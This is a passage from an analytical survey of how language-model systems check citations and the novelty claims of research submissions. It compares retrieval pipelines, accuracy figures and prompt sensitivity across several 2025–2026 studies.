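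As with a claim to be first, a single passage can refute the claim that NodeCast handles "only fixed graphs". To support the claim that it forecasts "only one hour ahead", the reviewer has to look through the whole paper, because a longer forecast could be in an appendix. A checker given only part of the paper should answer "undecidable" unless it finds a passage that contradicts the claim.

### Getting from the sentence to the right passage

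A citing sentence is often a poor search query. Suppose a submission includes the sentence "Unlike NodeCast [7], which handles only fixed graphs, our method follows roads as they open and close and runs twice as fast." The NodeCast paper can support or refute only the part about fixed graphs. A search with the whole sentence may return passages about speed, and a model may then mark the citation as wrong because the NodeCast paper doesn't mention the new method.

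In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) first have a language model rewrite the sentence. The model keeps only what the cited paper should support and joins the claims into one explicit statement with "The study" as its subject. The example would become "The study presents a method that handles only fixed graphs." The model then selects up to ten relevant sentences from the full text of the cited paper. A program matches these to the original text and discards any it can't find, which removes any evidence the model invented.

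He et al. tested this on 1,444 citations in information science, using 18 models to judge whether each citation was accurate. Compared with searching for the raw sentence, the method raised macro-F1 by an average of 12% for one type of model and 10% for the other. Most of the gain came from better evidence rather than from the clearer statement of the claim. The first rewriting step discards what the authors say about their own method, so a novelty check would instead need to keep that part and test it against the submission.

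Sarol and colleagues also found that the main difficulty was finding the evidence. Their search program picked 20 sentences from each cited article, but these included only about half the sentences that annotators had marked as relevant. Macro-F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.75 when the researchers supplied the annotators' evidence instead. But the annotators often disagreed about which sentences were relevant, so some of the program's apparently wrong selections may have been reasonable.

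Current models are very good at judging whether a citation is correct when they are given a passage from the cited paper. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave eight recent models 1,453 citing sentences, each with such a passage. When the models reasoned before answering, their macro-F1 for separating correct from incorrect citations was between 92% and 97%. They were much worse at identifying the type of error, and the best score across ten categories was 60%.

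The NodeCast case closely fits one of these categories. Liu, Zhou and colleagues call a citation "over-specific" if it presents a general finding as narrower than it is, as the claim that NodeCast handles only fixed graphs does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.17 and 0.52 on this category. They may still have noticed that something was wrong, but the type of error matters for judging novelty, because an overstated difference still deserves some credit, while one that the cited work contradicts may deserve none.

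The high scores for spotting errors would probably be lower on real papers. The annotators created the incorrect citations by distorting correct ones, and almost half were easy to spot because the passage contained nothing to support the claim. Incorrect citations also made up 65% of the test, far more than in published research.

This proportion strongly affects how far a reviewer can trust a warning. A checker might flag 95% of incorrect citations and 5% of correct ones. If 650 of 1,000 citations are incorrect, it flags about 618 of them and about 18 correct ones, so 97% of its warnings are right. If only 80 are incorrect, roughly the rate of serious citation errors in medicine, it flags 76 of them and 46 correct ones. Only 62% of its warnings are then right, so someone should read the cited passage before accusing anyone of misrepresenting it.

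### Where the comparison goes wrong

The simplest mistake is reading too little of the cited paper. *SemanticCite* (2025) criticises systems that check citations against abstracts alone, because they miss caveats, limitations and contradictory findings in the full text. In the worked example, the abstract of the NodeCast paper might describe only the main method, which works on fixed graphs, and a model that read only the abstract would accept the false claim. Sarol and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 0.43 with only the title and abstract and 0.52 with the 20 retrieved sentences, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Even their full-text version left out evidence in tables, figures and supplementary files.

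Afzal and colleagues' system has the same weakness, because it reads only the title, abstract and introduction of earlier papers. Their prompt includes an example in which authors dismiss an earlier paper as limited to simple datasets, although section 3.2 of that paper covers complex ones in different terms. The system could not catch that error unless the introduction also mentioned the complex datasets.

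Different names for the same idea cause another kind of error. If the NodeCast paper wrote about "evolving topologies" and never used the phrase "changing graphs", a search for matching words would miss section 5. Afzal and colleagues ask their model to consider whether different terms describe similar concepts. Papers also use the same word for different ideas. If the NodeCast paper calls its graphs "dynamic" because the traffic changes while the roads stay the same, a careless checker will wrongly report a contradiction.

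The cited paper may also exaggerate, since its authors had the same reasons to make their work sound general. For example, "NodeCast extends naturally to changing graphs" could be a remark in the conclusion with no experiment behind it. A checker that accepts this remark will deny the submission credit for being the first to make the idea work. The checker should look for a described procedure or a result in the cited paper, and treat an unsupported claim there as it would treat one in the submission.

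A model may also anchor on the citing paper's description, starting from that account and not moving far enough away from it. After reading that NodeCast handles only fixed graphs, it may look for passages about fixed graphs, find plenty and stop. Models can also be too charitable. In their reasoning, the models that Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested tended to correct wrong names and garbled terms in a citing sentence before judging it. In the same way, a model might read "handles only fixed graphs" as "was designed mainly for fixed graphs" and accept it.

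*OpenNovelty* guards against this by requiring word-for-word quotations from the full texts of both papers, each with its location. It does not allow the model to use the descriptions of the contributions as evidence. A program or a reader can easily confirm that a quotation appears in the paper, but not that it is the most relevant passage. The model could also describe what the earlier paper does before seeing the sentence that cites it. That may help only a little, as a similar precaution did in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

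### What other papers say about the same work

Papers by other researchers can provide independent evidence about an earlier work. If a third group reports that it ran NodeCast on a network with changing roads, the submission's claim that NodeCast handles only fixed graphs is probably false. This evidence takes time to build up, but others may have been citing the earlier paper for years.

Zhang and colleagues have shown how to collect such statements on a large scale. For papers from five leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2022, they extracted what later papers wrote about each one. GPT-4o sorted the statements into strengths, weaknesses and neutral mentions, then rewrote the strengths and weaknesses as review comments. They used the resulting 16,306 examples to train an automated reviewer, but the same extraction would also work for checking claimed differences.

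Agreement among several papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because authors copy from each other. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, noticed that the same misprints recur in references to a paper, and concluded that many authors copy references without reading the work. But someone could copy a reference and still read the paper, so misprints can't establish how many authors cite work they haven't read.

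Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in the content of citations. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim in the same original paper. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary paper that had cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary described the original claim slightly less faithfully, by 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Their descriptions also tended to be less faithful when the intermediary's description was less faithful. The average effect is tiny, but it shows that later descriptions of a work are not fully independent of each other.

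Many of the papers that cite a work can misreport it in the same way. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe a study that counted how many focus groups researchers had used in 220 published papers but did not recommend a number. The team behind the study later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% had presented its descriptive findings as a recommendation. A checker that took a majority vote among those articles would have wrongly concluded that the study made one.

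Competing research groups may also share a motive. If three groups have each published a method for graphs that change, all three gain from describing NodeCast as limited to fixed graphs. A paper that reports results from running NodeCast is therefore better evidence than several that only describe it in their introductions.

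## How is earlier work that the authors left out found and compared?

Checking only the cited papers can miss earlier work that the authors didn't know about or preferred not to mention. In 63% of the ICLR disputes described in the previous section, the submission had not cited the earlier work that the reviewer named. An automated reviewer therefore has to search for uncited work. It turns the submission's claims into search queries, narrows the results to a few papers and compares those with the submission. Current searches seem to miss many relevant papers, so an empty result is weak evidence of novelty.

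### From the reference list to twenty papers

Afzal and colleagues' search starts with the papers cited in the submission. The system matches the reference list to Semantic Scholar to get each cited paper's title, abstract and date. GPT-4.1 then writes five keyword queries, and the system runs them on the same database to find papers that the submission doesn't cite. It discards any results published after the submission date, and any with exactly the same title as the submission, because those are probably preprints of it.

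The cited and uncited papers go into one pool, and the system ranks them by similarity to the submission. A program called SPECTER2 turns each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Papers on related subjects tend to get similar lists, even if they use different words. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

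cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the submission's embedding is (3, 4), its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Two earlier papers have embeddings of the same length, at (4, 3) and (4, −3). The first scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the second scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the first ranks higher.

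A high score means two papers cover similar subjects, but their contributions may still differ. A survey of traffic forecasting could outrank the one paper that already contains the submission's method. A language model therefore reorders the list, with instructions to focus on methods, problems and novelty claims, and the top 20 papers go on to the next stage.

The system downloads these papers and extracts their introductions. GPT-4.1 summarises each one under the six headings given earlier, from methods to novelty claims. The summaries keep the input short, because models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer. GPT-4.1 then combines the summaries into the overview of the research area that the comparison step uses. This overview is meant to supply some of the background knowledge that an expert reviewer would have.

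Afzal and colleagues tested parts of this search on 100 ICLR submissions. Without the language model's reordering, 71% of the top ten papers stayed the same. When the system used keyword search alone, without the reference list, only 32% did. Most of the papers that the system ranks closest therefore seem to come from the authors' own references. Relying on those references is reasonable when authors cite their competitors, but it's a weakness if they leave out a whole line of research. The test also measured only agreement with the full system, so it doesn't show how many papers anticipating a submission any version would find.

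Uncited papers also get less attention in the comparison. Their summaries contribute to the map, but the comparison prompt lists them separately, by title only. For cited papers, it includes the sentences in which the authors discuss them. This may be one reason the system based its main assessment on cited work.

### A separate search for each contribution

*OpenNovelty*, which researchers at Fudan University and the company WisPaper.AI released in January 2026, searches for earlier papers instead of taking them from the submission's reference list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the submission up to that list and extracts its main task and up to three claimed contributions. For each of these, it writes a search query and two paraphrases, which makes 6 to 12 queries per submission. The queries can't include method names that the authors invented, because earlier papers wouldn't contain them. For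 the fictional search system from the first section, a query might be "Find papers about language models that decide when to search".

A submission's queries typically return 800 to 1,000 papers. The system keeps only those the search engine rates as a complete match for the query, which removes about 80%. It then removes duplicates, the submission itself and papers published after it. It keeps at most 50 papers on the main task and ten for each contribution. For one submission about training AI agents, the system reduced 2,328 results to 73. It ignores citation counts, because a paper from last month may have no citations and still be the most relevant.

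The system maps the field using the titles and abstracts of papers on the main task. It compares the submission more closely with the papers it found for individual contributions. Claude receives the full text of the submission and one earlier paper, and decides whether that paper refutes each claim of novelty, or answers that the relationship is unclear. Each comparison is separate, so a judgement about one paper can't influence the next.

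To refute a claim, Claude must give quotations from both papers. If a program can't find these quotations in the papers, it changes the verdict to "cannot refute". The system's statistics also group unclear cases with claims that it could not refute. These rules protect authors from invented accusations, but they also make the system miss some real matches.

The team ran the system on more than 500 highly rated submissions to ICLR 2026 and published the reports. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the system can find closely related papers that authors overlooked. *OpenNovelty* gives no figures for how often the system does so or how often its refutations are correct. The team planned to measure this using cases where human reviewers had cited specific earlier work against a novelty claim.

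### Ranking papers with a similarity graph

Mostafa, Nguyen and Ahmadi (2026), in *Are We Truly Innovating?*, summarise papers before ranking them. A small language model describes the submission in five fields: core ideas, methods, contributions, data and experiments. The system searches Semantic Scholar with these descriptions, and the model describes each result in the same five fields. The similarity between two papers is the average of their cosine similarities in the five fields.

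The system then builds a graph that links any two papers whose similarity is above a threshold. The final ranking gives 70% of the weight to a paper's similarity to the submission and 30% to its centrality. A paper has high centrality if it is closely linked to the other papers in the graph.

Averaging the five fields can put the wrong paper first. Suppose an earlier paper uses the submission's method on different data. It might score 0.9 for ideas, methods and contributions, and 0.2 for data and experiments, for an average of 0.62. Another paper tests a different method on the same data. It scores 0.5 in the first three fields and 0.9 in the other two, for an average of 0.66. The second paper ranks higher, although only the first threatens the novelty claim. Centrality can similarly rank a paper from a distant field too low, because that paper resembles few of the others.

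The model that gives the verdict learned from novelty judgements in about 100,000 reviews for ICLR and NeurIPS. On a four-level novelty scale, it matched the human reviewers on 62% of 500 test papers with the search and 60% without it. Seven other models mostly rated papers as moderately or highly novel, whatever the reviewers concluded.

Mostafa and colleagues also tested whether the system could recognise copies of ten papers from 2023 after they had changed the vocabulary and sentence structure but kept the ideas, methods and experimental claims. The system identified nine of the originals and gave those nine copies a low novelty score. None of the seven other models identified more than four, and a separate tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, described all ten copies as novel.

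The result is promising, but the test was small and fairly easy for this system. A reworded copy matches the original in all five fields, whereas a real earlier paper that anticipates the work may match only one of its contributions. The test also contained no new papers, so it can't show how often the system would falsely accuse one.

### Looking for missing competitors

In January 2026, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues at Google presented *ScholarPeer*, a system that divides reviewing among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One agent searches the literature, looks for gaps in the results and searches again for recent preprints and concurrent work. A second turns the results into a short history of the field. A third looks for the best methods on the datasets the submission uses and lists any competitors the authors left out.

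The third agent's approach doesn't depend on how a competing paper describes its method, which is useful because two papers may use completely different terms but report results on the same dataset. The system also writes one question about each contribution claim and answers it using a web search.

Goyal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the system's reviews with those of other automated reviewers. Claude rated the new system's review above one by the larger version of DeepReview for 90.5% of papers. In another test, on 200 papers, the new system won 85% of comparisons with the reviewer from AI Scientist-v2. Its win rate fell to 76% without the search for missing competitors and 59% without the questions and answers. A review costs about $1.20 and takes about ten minutes. The comparisons measure the overall quality of the reviews and don't show how many papers that anticipate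 a submission's ideas the system finds.

### How much of each earlier paper the systems read

The table compares these systems with the search that Phan and colleagues used to check what reviewers said about novelty.

| System | How it finds earlier papers | What it reads of them | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Database queries | Title and abstract | Anything that appears only in the main text |
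| Afzal and colleagues | Reference list and five queries | Title, abstract and introduction | Methods and results that appear only in later sections |
| Mostafa and colleagues | Database queries from five fields | Summaries in the same five fields | Details that the summaries leave out |
| *OpenNovelty* | 6 to 12 queries | Full text, or the abstract if the full text is unavailable | Figures, tables, pseudocode and many formulas |
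| Goyal and colleagues | Web search limited to leading conferences and arXiv, a preprint server | Search results, which an agent condenses into a history | Work published only elsewhere, such as in journals |

As the NodeCast example showed, a system that reads only the abstract or introduction can miss a method in a later section. A full-text comparison can find it, but only if the search returns the paper. In the search by Afzal and colleagues, a paper's initial rank depends on its title and abstract, so if the NodeCast paper came 40th, reading the top 20 papers in full would not help.

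Every system also depends on what its search engine covers. *OpenNovelty* warns that very recent preprints, non-English papers and work in specialist repositories may be missing from its index.

### Why an empty search proves little

Phan and colleagues point out that in checks of this kind, the verdict "novel" gains support whenever the search finds nothing similar, while "not novel" requires a specific paper that anticipates the submission. In their test, statements that a paper was novel had stronger support than statements that it was not, both for the human reviewers and for all five automated ones, so the pattern comes from the way the check works.

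A bad search therefore makes papers look more novel. Researchers who audited the search that Phan and colleagues used found that it had returned only 34% of the works the reviewers cited.

In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 papers are new and the other 500 each have an earlier paper that anticipates them. The search reports a false match for 25 of the new papers (5%) and finds nothing for the other 475. The table shows how the results change if the search finds 70% or 30% of the anticipating papers.

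| | Search finds 70% | Search finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| New papers with no match | 475 | 475 |
| Anticipated papers with no match | 150 | 350 |
| Probability that a paper is new if the search finds nothing | 76% | 58% |
| Probability that a paper is new if the search reports a match | 7% | 14% |

With the better search, 625 papers have no match and 475 of them are new, or 76%. With the worse one, 825 have no match and 475 of them are new, or about 58%, which is hardly better than the 50% before the search. A reviewer who used the worse search and treated every empty result as proof of novelty would wrongly accept 350 papers as new.

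A match is still strong evidence against novelty even with the worse search. It lowers the probability that the paper is new from 50% to 14%, although someone still has to read the matching paper.

Reviewers cite papers for many reasons, so the 34% in the audit is not exactly a detection rate. But if a search found 34% of the earlier papers that anticipated a claim, finding none would raise the probability that the claim is novel only to 59%.

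A system can easily have a low detection rate because it can miss the earlier paper at several stages. Suppose the database contains 95% of anticipating papers, the queries return 80% of those, the ranking keeps 80% of what remains and the comparison correctly identifies 70% of the rest. Each stage works fairly well, but together they detect only 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 43%. With the same 5% false alarm rate, an empty search would then raise the probability of novelty to 62%.

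More queries help if they find different papers. If two independent searches each find 30% of the earlier papers that anticipate a claim, together they would find 51%, because both would miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Paraphrases of one query are far from independent, because they share its meaning and usually many of its words. In *OpenNovelty*, removing duplicates from the results for the main task typically shortens the list by 20–50%.

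An automated reviewer should therefore report how it searched as well as what it found. "No match among 30 papers from one search engine" gives the reader a better idea of the evidence than "the contribution is novel". *OpenNovelty* instructs the model to make the limited scope of the search clear in the summary.

### Concurrent work and the submission's own preprint

Two groups sometimes develop the same idea at about the same time. If one group's paper came out a week before the other's submission, the submission was not the first, but its authors may not have known about the earlier paper and could hardly have discussed it. An automated reviewer can report both dates and let a human decide how much the overlap should count.

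The dates can be wrong or imprecise. Phan and colleagues exclude papers only if they appeared after the year of submission, so a paper from November could count as earlier work for a submission from January of the same year. *OpenNovelty* infers the submission's date from its web address or first page, or asks a language model, and sometimes finds only the year.

The cutoff for prior work should be the date when the paper first became public, which can be earlier than its submission date. Suppose the authors post a preprint in March and submit the paper to a conference in September, while another group publishes the same method in June. A filter based on the submission date would count the June paper as prior work, although it appeared after the preprint. In anonymous review, finding the preprint's date may require help from an editor who knows who the authors are.

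The submission's own preprint can also appear in the search results and be mistaken for earlier work that anticipates it. Afzal and colleagues remove results with exactly the same title as the submission, but this misses the preprint if the authors have changed the title. *OpenNovelty* also compares identifiers and file addresses, and has Claude flag close neighbours in the map that look like another version of the submission. It separately reports passages of at least 30 words that two papers share, and leaves a human to interpret them, since shared text could mean plagiarism or two versions by the same authors.

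The search by Phan and colleagues returned the reviewed paper itself for 56–70% of reviews. Removing it lowered every reviewer's novelty support score by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because the paper's own abstract had counted as support for praise of its novelty. In a system that looks for earlier papers with the same ideas, the same mistake could instead make a new paper look like a copy.

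### Different terms for the same idea

Earlier papers with the same idea are especially hard to find when they come from another field. Suppose the submission presents a method for forecasting traffic on a changing road network, and electrical engineers have already published the same method for "power grids with switching topology". A keyword search for "traffic" and "roads" would miss their paper. Comparing embeddings of the abstracts might not help much either, because the abstracts are about different subjects even though the mathematics is the same.

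The paraphrases in *OpenNovelty* are meant to handle differences in wording while keeping the meaning of the original query. The instructions allow established terms and standard abbreviations but forbid the model to invent synonyms or broaden the query, so a query about road traffic will stay about road traffic. An additional query that described the mathematical problem without the application, such as "forecasting on graphs whose links change", would be more likely to find the power-grid paper, but it would also return more irrelevant papers for the next stage to remove.

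*OpenNovelty* warns that authors could exploit this weakness by using vague terms or leaving out connections to earlier work, making that work harder to find. If an automated reviewer bases its search on the authors' wording, that wording can affect its verdict even when the comparison is sound.

### New combinations of known parts

A submission may combine parts that are each already known. Suppose one earlier paper introduced a confidence trigger for search, another introduced a store of past search results, and the submission combines the two. A system that compares the submission with one paper at a time will correctly find that neither paper contains the combination, so neither refutes the claim that it is new. But these comparisons don't test whether the combination would be obvious to someone who had read both papers.

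How the authors list their contributions can change the result. If they list the trigger and the store separately, the system may find an earlier paper for each and report that nothing is new. But the combination could still be original under the NeurIPS guidelines, and it might work much better than either part alone.

A map of the research area can help here, because it shows the model several earlier papers together. The system could also search for the combination as a separate claim and record which earlier paper contains each part. A reviewer could then ask whether combining the parts required a new idea or produced a result that none of them could achieve alone.

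## Does checking against prior work make verdicts more accurate?

Checking against prior work can make verdicts more accurate, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Afzal and colleagues report that their system agreed with human reviewers about novelty more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found that earlier papers helped some models but not others, and that small changes to the instructions often mattered more. Neither group tested whether checking makes a reviewer less sensitive to bold wording.

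### Agreement with human reviewers

Afzal and colleagues tested their system on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. GPT-4.1 gathered the scattered comments on novelty in a human review into one paragraph, which served as the reference. It then compared the system's assessment with that paragraph in three ways:

- For agreement on reasoning, it picked out two or three central judgements in the reference, such as "the method is a small variation on SearchAll", and looked for the same ones in the assessment.
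- For agreement on conclusions, it decided whether each text found the novelty sufficient, insufficient or mixed, and compared the answers.
- A positive shift means that the assessment was favourable where the reference was negative or neutral. A negative shift is the opposite.

They also compared human reviews of the same paper with each other, and ran three other systems. OpenReviewer, a small model trained on 79,000 expert reviews, can't search. DeepReviewer, the model behind DeepReview, searches the literature. Scideator is a tool for developing research ideas, and its novelty check received only titles and abstracts.

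| Compared with the reference | Same reasoning | Same conclusion | Positive shift | Negative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System by Afzal and colleagues | 86.5% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| Another human reviewer | 65.1% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 50.6% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 42.4% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Scideator | 23.7% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |

Having seen the papers in training probably doesn't explain the system's lead. Only 11 of the 182 papers were on arXiv before GPT-4.1's training data ended, whereas DeepReviewer's training data included the whole test set.

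The system's 75.3% agreement with human reviews is only about nine points higher than a program would get by always answering "insufficient." About 66% of the human reviews were negative about novelty, so such a program would match that share of them. Human reviewers agreed with each other less often than that.

It also leaned towards "novel", with a positive shift of 16.3% and a negative shift of 3.0%, even though the model was repeatedly prompted to look for overstated novelty. Part of this imbalance comes from the sample, because most of the reference verdicts were negative, which left more room to be too kind than too harsh. The human figure of 6.7% is an unreliable baseline, because neither of the two human reviewers is the correct one. Swapping which review counts as the reference would roughly exchange the 6.7% and the 15.0%.

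Searching the literature did not reliably prevent leniency. DeepReviewer, which can search, had the largest positive shift, while OpenReviewer, which can't, came close to the human figure. In a test on other papers, Phan and colleagues found DeepReview less favourable than human reviewers. The human reviews in that test were mostly positive, so a system that gives middling verdicts could look harsh in that test and lenient in this one.

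Scideator's positive shift of zero is puzzling. Afzal and colleagues print an example in which it rates a paper as novel and the human reference rates the novelty as limited, which should be a positive shift by their definition.

### GPT-4.1 on both sides of the comparison

Afzal and colleagues tested the prompt on the same 182 papers whose reviews they had studied to write it. They took general habits from those reviews, not the answers for individual papers, but the prompt may still work better on these papers than on new submissions, and they don't report testing it on any.

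GPT-4.1 also wrote the references, produced the system's assessments and judged how well they matched. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges can prefer text from their own model family. The instructions for writing the references contained a sample paragraph about a method with "limited novelty" that builds on existing techniques, which is also how the system tends to describe papers. Reviews by OpenReviewer and DeepReviewer went through the same rewriting step, so differences in style shouldn't have hurt their scores much. But rewriting can't remove habits of judgement common to GPT-4.1's references, assessments and scoring.

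Assessments that cover more aspects of a paper also tend to score higher on the reasoning measure. Human reviewers often discuss different aspects and so don't match each other, but an assessment that covers several aspects can match each of them. Afzal and colleagues suggest this as one reason the system beat the human baseline. GPT-4.1 rated 52.1% of the system's assessments as deep, compared with 11.5% of the human ones. The measure doesn't penalise extra objections, so a system could raise its score by listing every objection it can generate, including wrong ones.

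Three PhD students read an expert's novelty review of a paper, then two anonymous assessments of the same paper, and chose the better assessment on four criteria. They preferred the system to OpenReviewer in 74% of comparisons, to DeepReviewer in 39% and to a human reviewer in 36%. Ties were common, making up 41% of the comparisons with human reviewers. By this measure the system is about as good as a human reviewer or slightly better, a much smaller advantage than its 21-point lead in the automatic scores. The students made only 100 judgements, and they agreed on about half of the cases they shared.

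Afzal and colleagues also checked 50 factual claims from the comparison step against the papers. They found 34 accurate and 14 partly accurate, usually because the author or year was wrong. The other two were wrong, and one confused attacks on text with attacks on images. The system therefore rarely invented its evidence, but a true statement about an earlier paper can still be a poor reason to deny a submission credit.

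### Most of the gain came from the instructions

To find out what produced the improvement, Afzal and colleagues built the system up one part at a time.

| Version | Same reasoning | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.3% | 24.7% |
| Prompt based on human reviews | 80.0% | 71.5% |
| Plus structured summaries of earlier papers | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Plus an overview of the research area (full system) | 86.5% | 75.3% |

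The better prompt raised agreement on conclusions by 47 points, and all the later additions together added about four more. Even if every conclusion the model matched with the simple prompt had been negative, those matches would cover little more than a third of the negative reviews, so it must have missed most of the negative verdicts. The overview of the research area barely affected the conclusions.

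No version leaves out only the citation contexts or only the earlier papers, so the experiment can't show how much either contributes. A carefully instructed model came close to the reviewers' verdicts, but it might have come nearly as close with less to read.

### A test on clear cases

Sternlicht and colleagues instead picked papers whose novelty, or lack of it, was hardly in dispute. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract passages that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality from the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its average rating was in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers met the reverse of each condition. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. A PhD student checked 50 of the extracted passages and agreed with the model's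 reading of 47.

These labels also reflect general quality, since the ratings had to be very high or very low. That should make the test easier, because a judge could do well just by recognising good papers.

A second set contained 154 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from only the name of a research area. Sternlicht and colleagues paired each idea with a top-rated paper and assumed that the paper was more novel. A computer science professor compared 30 of these pairs without knowing which idea was which, and chose the human idea as more novel in all 30. The best judge had got 25 of the same pairs wrong.

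Six models judged the ideas: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They saw only abstracts, without results or comparisons with other methods. They decided whether a single idea was novel enough for a leading conference in one task, and chose the more novel of two ideas in the other.

With the standard prompt, the models' macro-F1 scores (out of 100) on single human papers ranged from 60.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 80.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. On pairs of human papers, the models chose correctly 74–84% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50 on either task, so these results are poor for papers from opposite ends of the ratings.

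### One sentence can change the verdict

Sternlicht and colleagues tried six prompts. One said that conference reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel, and asked which it was. Another didn't mention the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. When GPT-5.4 compared human papers with machine-written ideas, switching from the first of these prompts to the second reduced its accuracy from 93.5% to 40.9% and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so mistakes in the labels can't explain these changes.

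The two questions aren't quite equivalent. No reviewer had ever seen the machine-written ideas, so a judge could answer the first question correctly by picking the idea that looked like a real conference paper. Sternlicht and colleagues found the same pattern after rewriting all the ideas in the same format, so a purely stylistic clue is unlikely. The content could still have revealed which idea was machine-written.

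The pairs of human-written papers matter more for peer review, and the judges' accuracy changed less on them. The same change of prompt lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 came from ties, which counted as failures and rose from 11.0% to 35.7% of pairs. If a tie counts as half right, the model's accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

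The best instructions also depend on the model. The standard prompt includes a warning not to give credit for trivial combinations of known methods. Removing this and two similar warnings raised GPT-5.4's score on single human papers by 10.0 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Someone who tunes a prompt for one model and then switches to another could make the verdicts worse without noticing.

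The prompt can change which of two idea generators looks better. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared its own ideas with those of Claude Opus 4.5, it chose the Opus ideas 38.3% of the time with one prompt and 66.9% with another.

### Five abstracts or an unlimited search

To test whether seeing prior work helps, Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges the abstracts of five related papers with each idea and asked them to assess its novelty against those papers. The table shows scores without and with the abstracts for five of the judges. In the two columns for pairs, a tie counts as half right.

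| Judge | Single human papers | Pairs of human papers | Human paper against machine-written idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 → 76.4 | 81.5 → 84.7 | 72.1 → 82.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 → 80.2 | 82.8 → 86.0 | 88.0 → 88.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 → 72.8 | 87.0 → 85.1 | 66.6 → 64.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 → 66.7 | 85.4 → 85.7 | 77.3 → 77.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 → 72.6 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 80.5 → 76.3 |

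Only three of these changes were statistically significant: both gains of about 6 points on single papers, and Claude Opus 4.5's gain of almost 11 points in the last column. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained almost 11 points on that comparison, but its gain was not significant. Claude Opus 4.6, the best judge of single papers, gained nothing there. Mostafa and colleagues, whose system is described earlier, likewise found that search improved agreement with reviewers by only two points.

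Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict by GPT-5.4 into a wrong one. In some, GPT-5.4 stopped rating a paper as novel because of a single similar paper. For example, one submission studied how a visual mistake by one AI agent grows as other agents build on it. GPT-5.4 first rated this as novel, but when given a 2024 paper on mistakes that grow within a single model, it judged that the new setting added little. In other cases, it matched each part of an idea to a different earlier paper and dismissed the combination, which the reviewers had praised.

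The opposite mistake also occurred. One machine-written idea proposed learning about taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 classified it as "a broad composition of known components". With them, it changed its verdict to novel on the grounds that none of the five papers covered the whole idea, treating those papers as if they were the whole literature. The prompt may have contributed to this by defining novelty relative to the papers provided.

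A more thorough search didn't produce better verdicts either. Sternlicht and colleagues let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search arXiv without limit before judging each idea. On the set with machine-written ideas, it scored 78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. But they didn't run GPT-5.6 Sol without search, so we can't tell from its score whether searching helped that model.

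All these searches were also seriously limited by their cutoff date. To keep out preprints of the test papers, Sternlicht and colleagues excluded everything published after 1 March 2025, more than six months before the conference deadline. Many of the closest competing papers would have appeared in those months, and reviewers could have known about them.

### Systems built to judge novelty

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two systems designed for this task. The Idea Novelty Checker retrieves and ranks earlier papers before giving a verdict, and the novelty check from AI Scientist-v2 searches in up to ten rounds. Both scored 8 to 29 points lower than the cheapest simple prompt and cost up to 32 times as much. Shahid, the second author of their paper, also led the work on the Idea Novelty Checker, so the researchers had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

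The separate scores for novel and less novel papers let us calculate how many of each a judge called novel. These are the results on the human papers, with the total cost of judging the whole set.

| Judge | Novel papers called novel (of 154) | Less novel papers called novel (of 145) | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | | | | |
| Cheapest prompt | 105 | 29 | 73.9 | $2.43 |
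| Standard prompt | 128 | 32 | 80.6 | $13.67 |
| Standard prompt and five abstracts | 128 | 33 | 80.2 | $24.84 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 143 | 105 | 56.0 | $30.11 |
| AI Scientist-v2 check | 140 | 83 | 65.2 | $77.91 |
| **GPT-5.4** | | | | |
| Cheapest prompt | 87 | 13 | 72.6 | $4.66 |
| Standard prompt | 69 | 10 | 66.6 | $15.68 |
| Standard prompt and five abstracts | 87 | 13 | 72.6 | $19.36 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 144 | 113 | 52.1 | $29.98 |
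| AI Scientist-v2 check | 28 | 9 | 48.1 | $27.41 |

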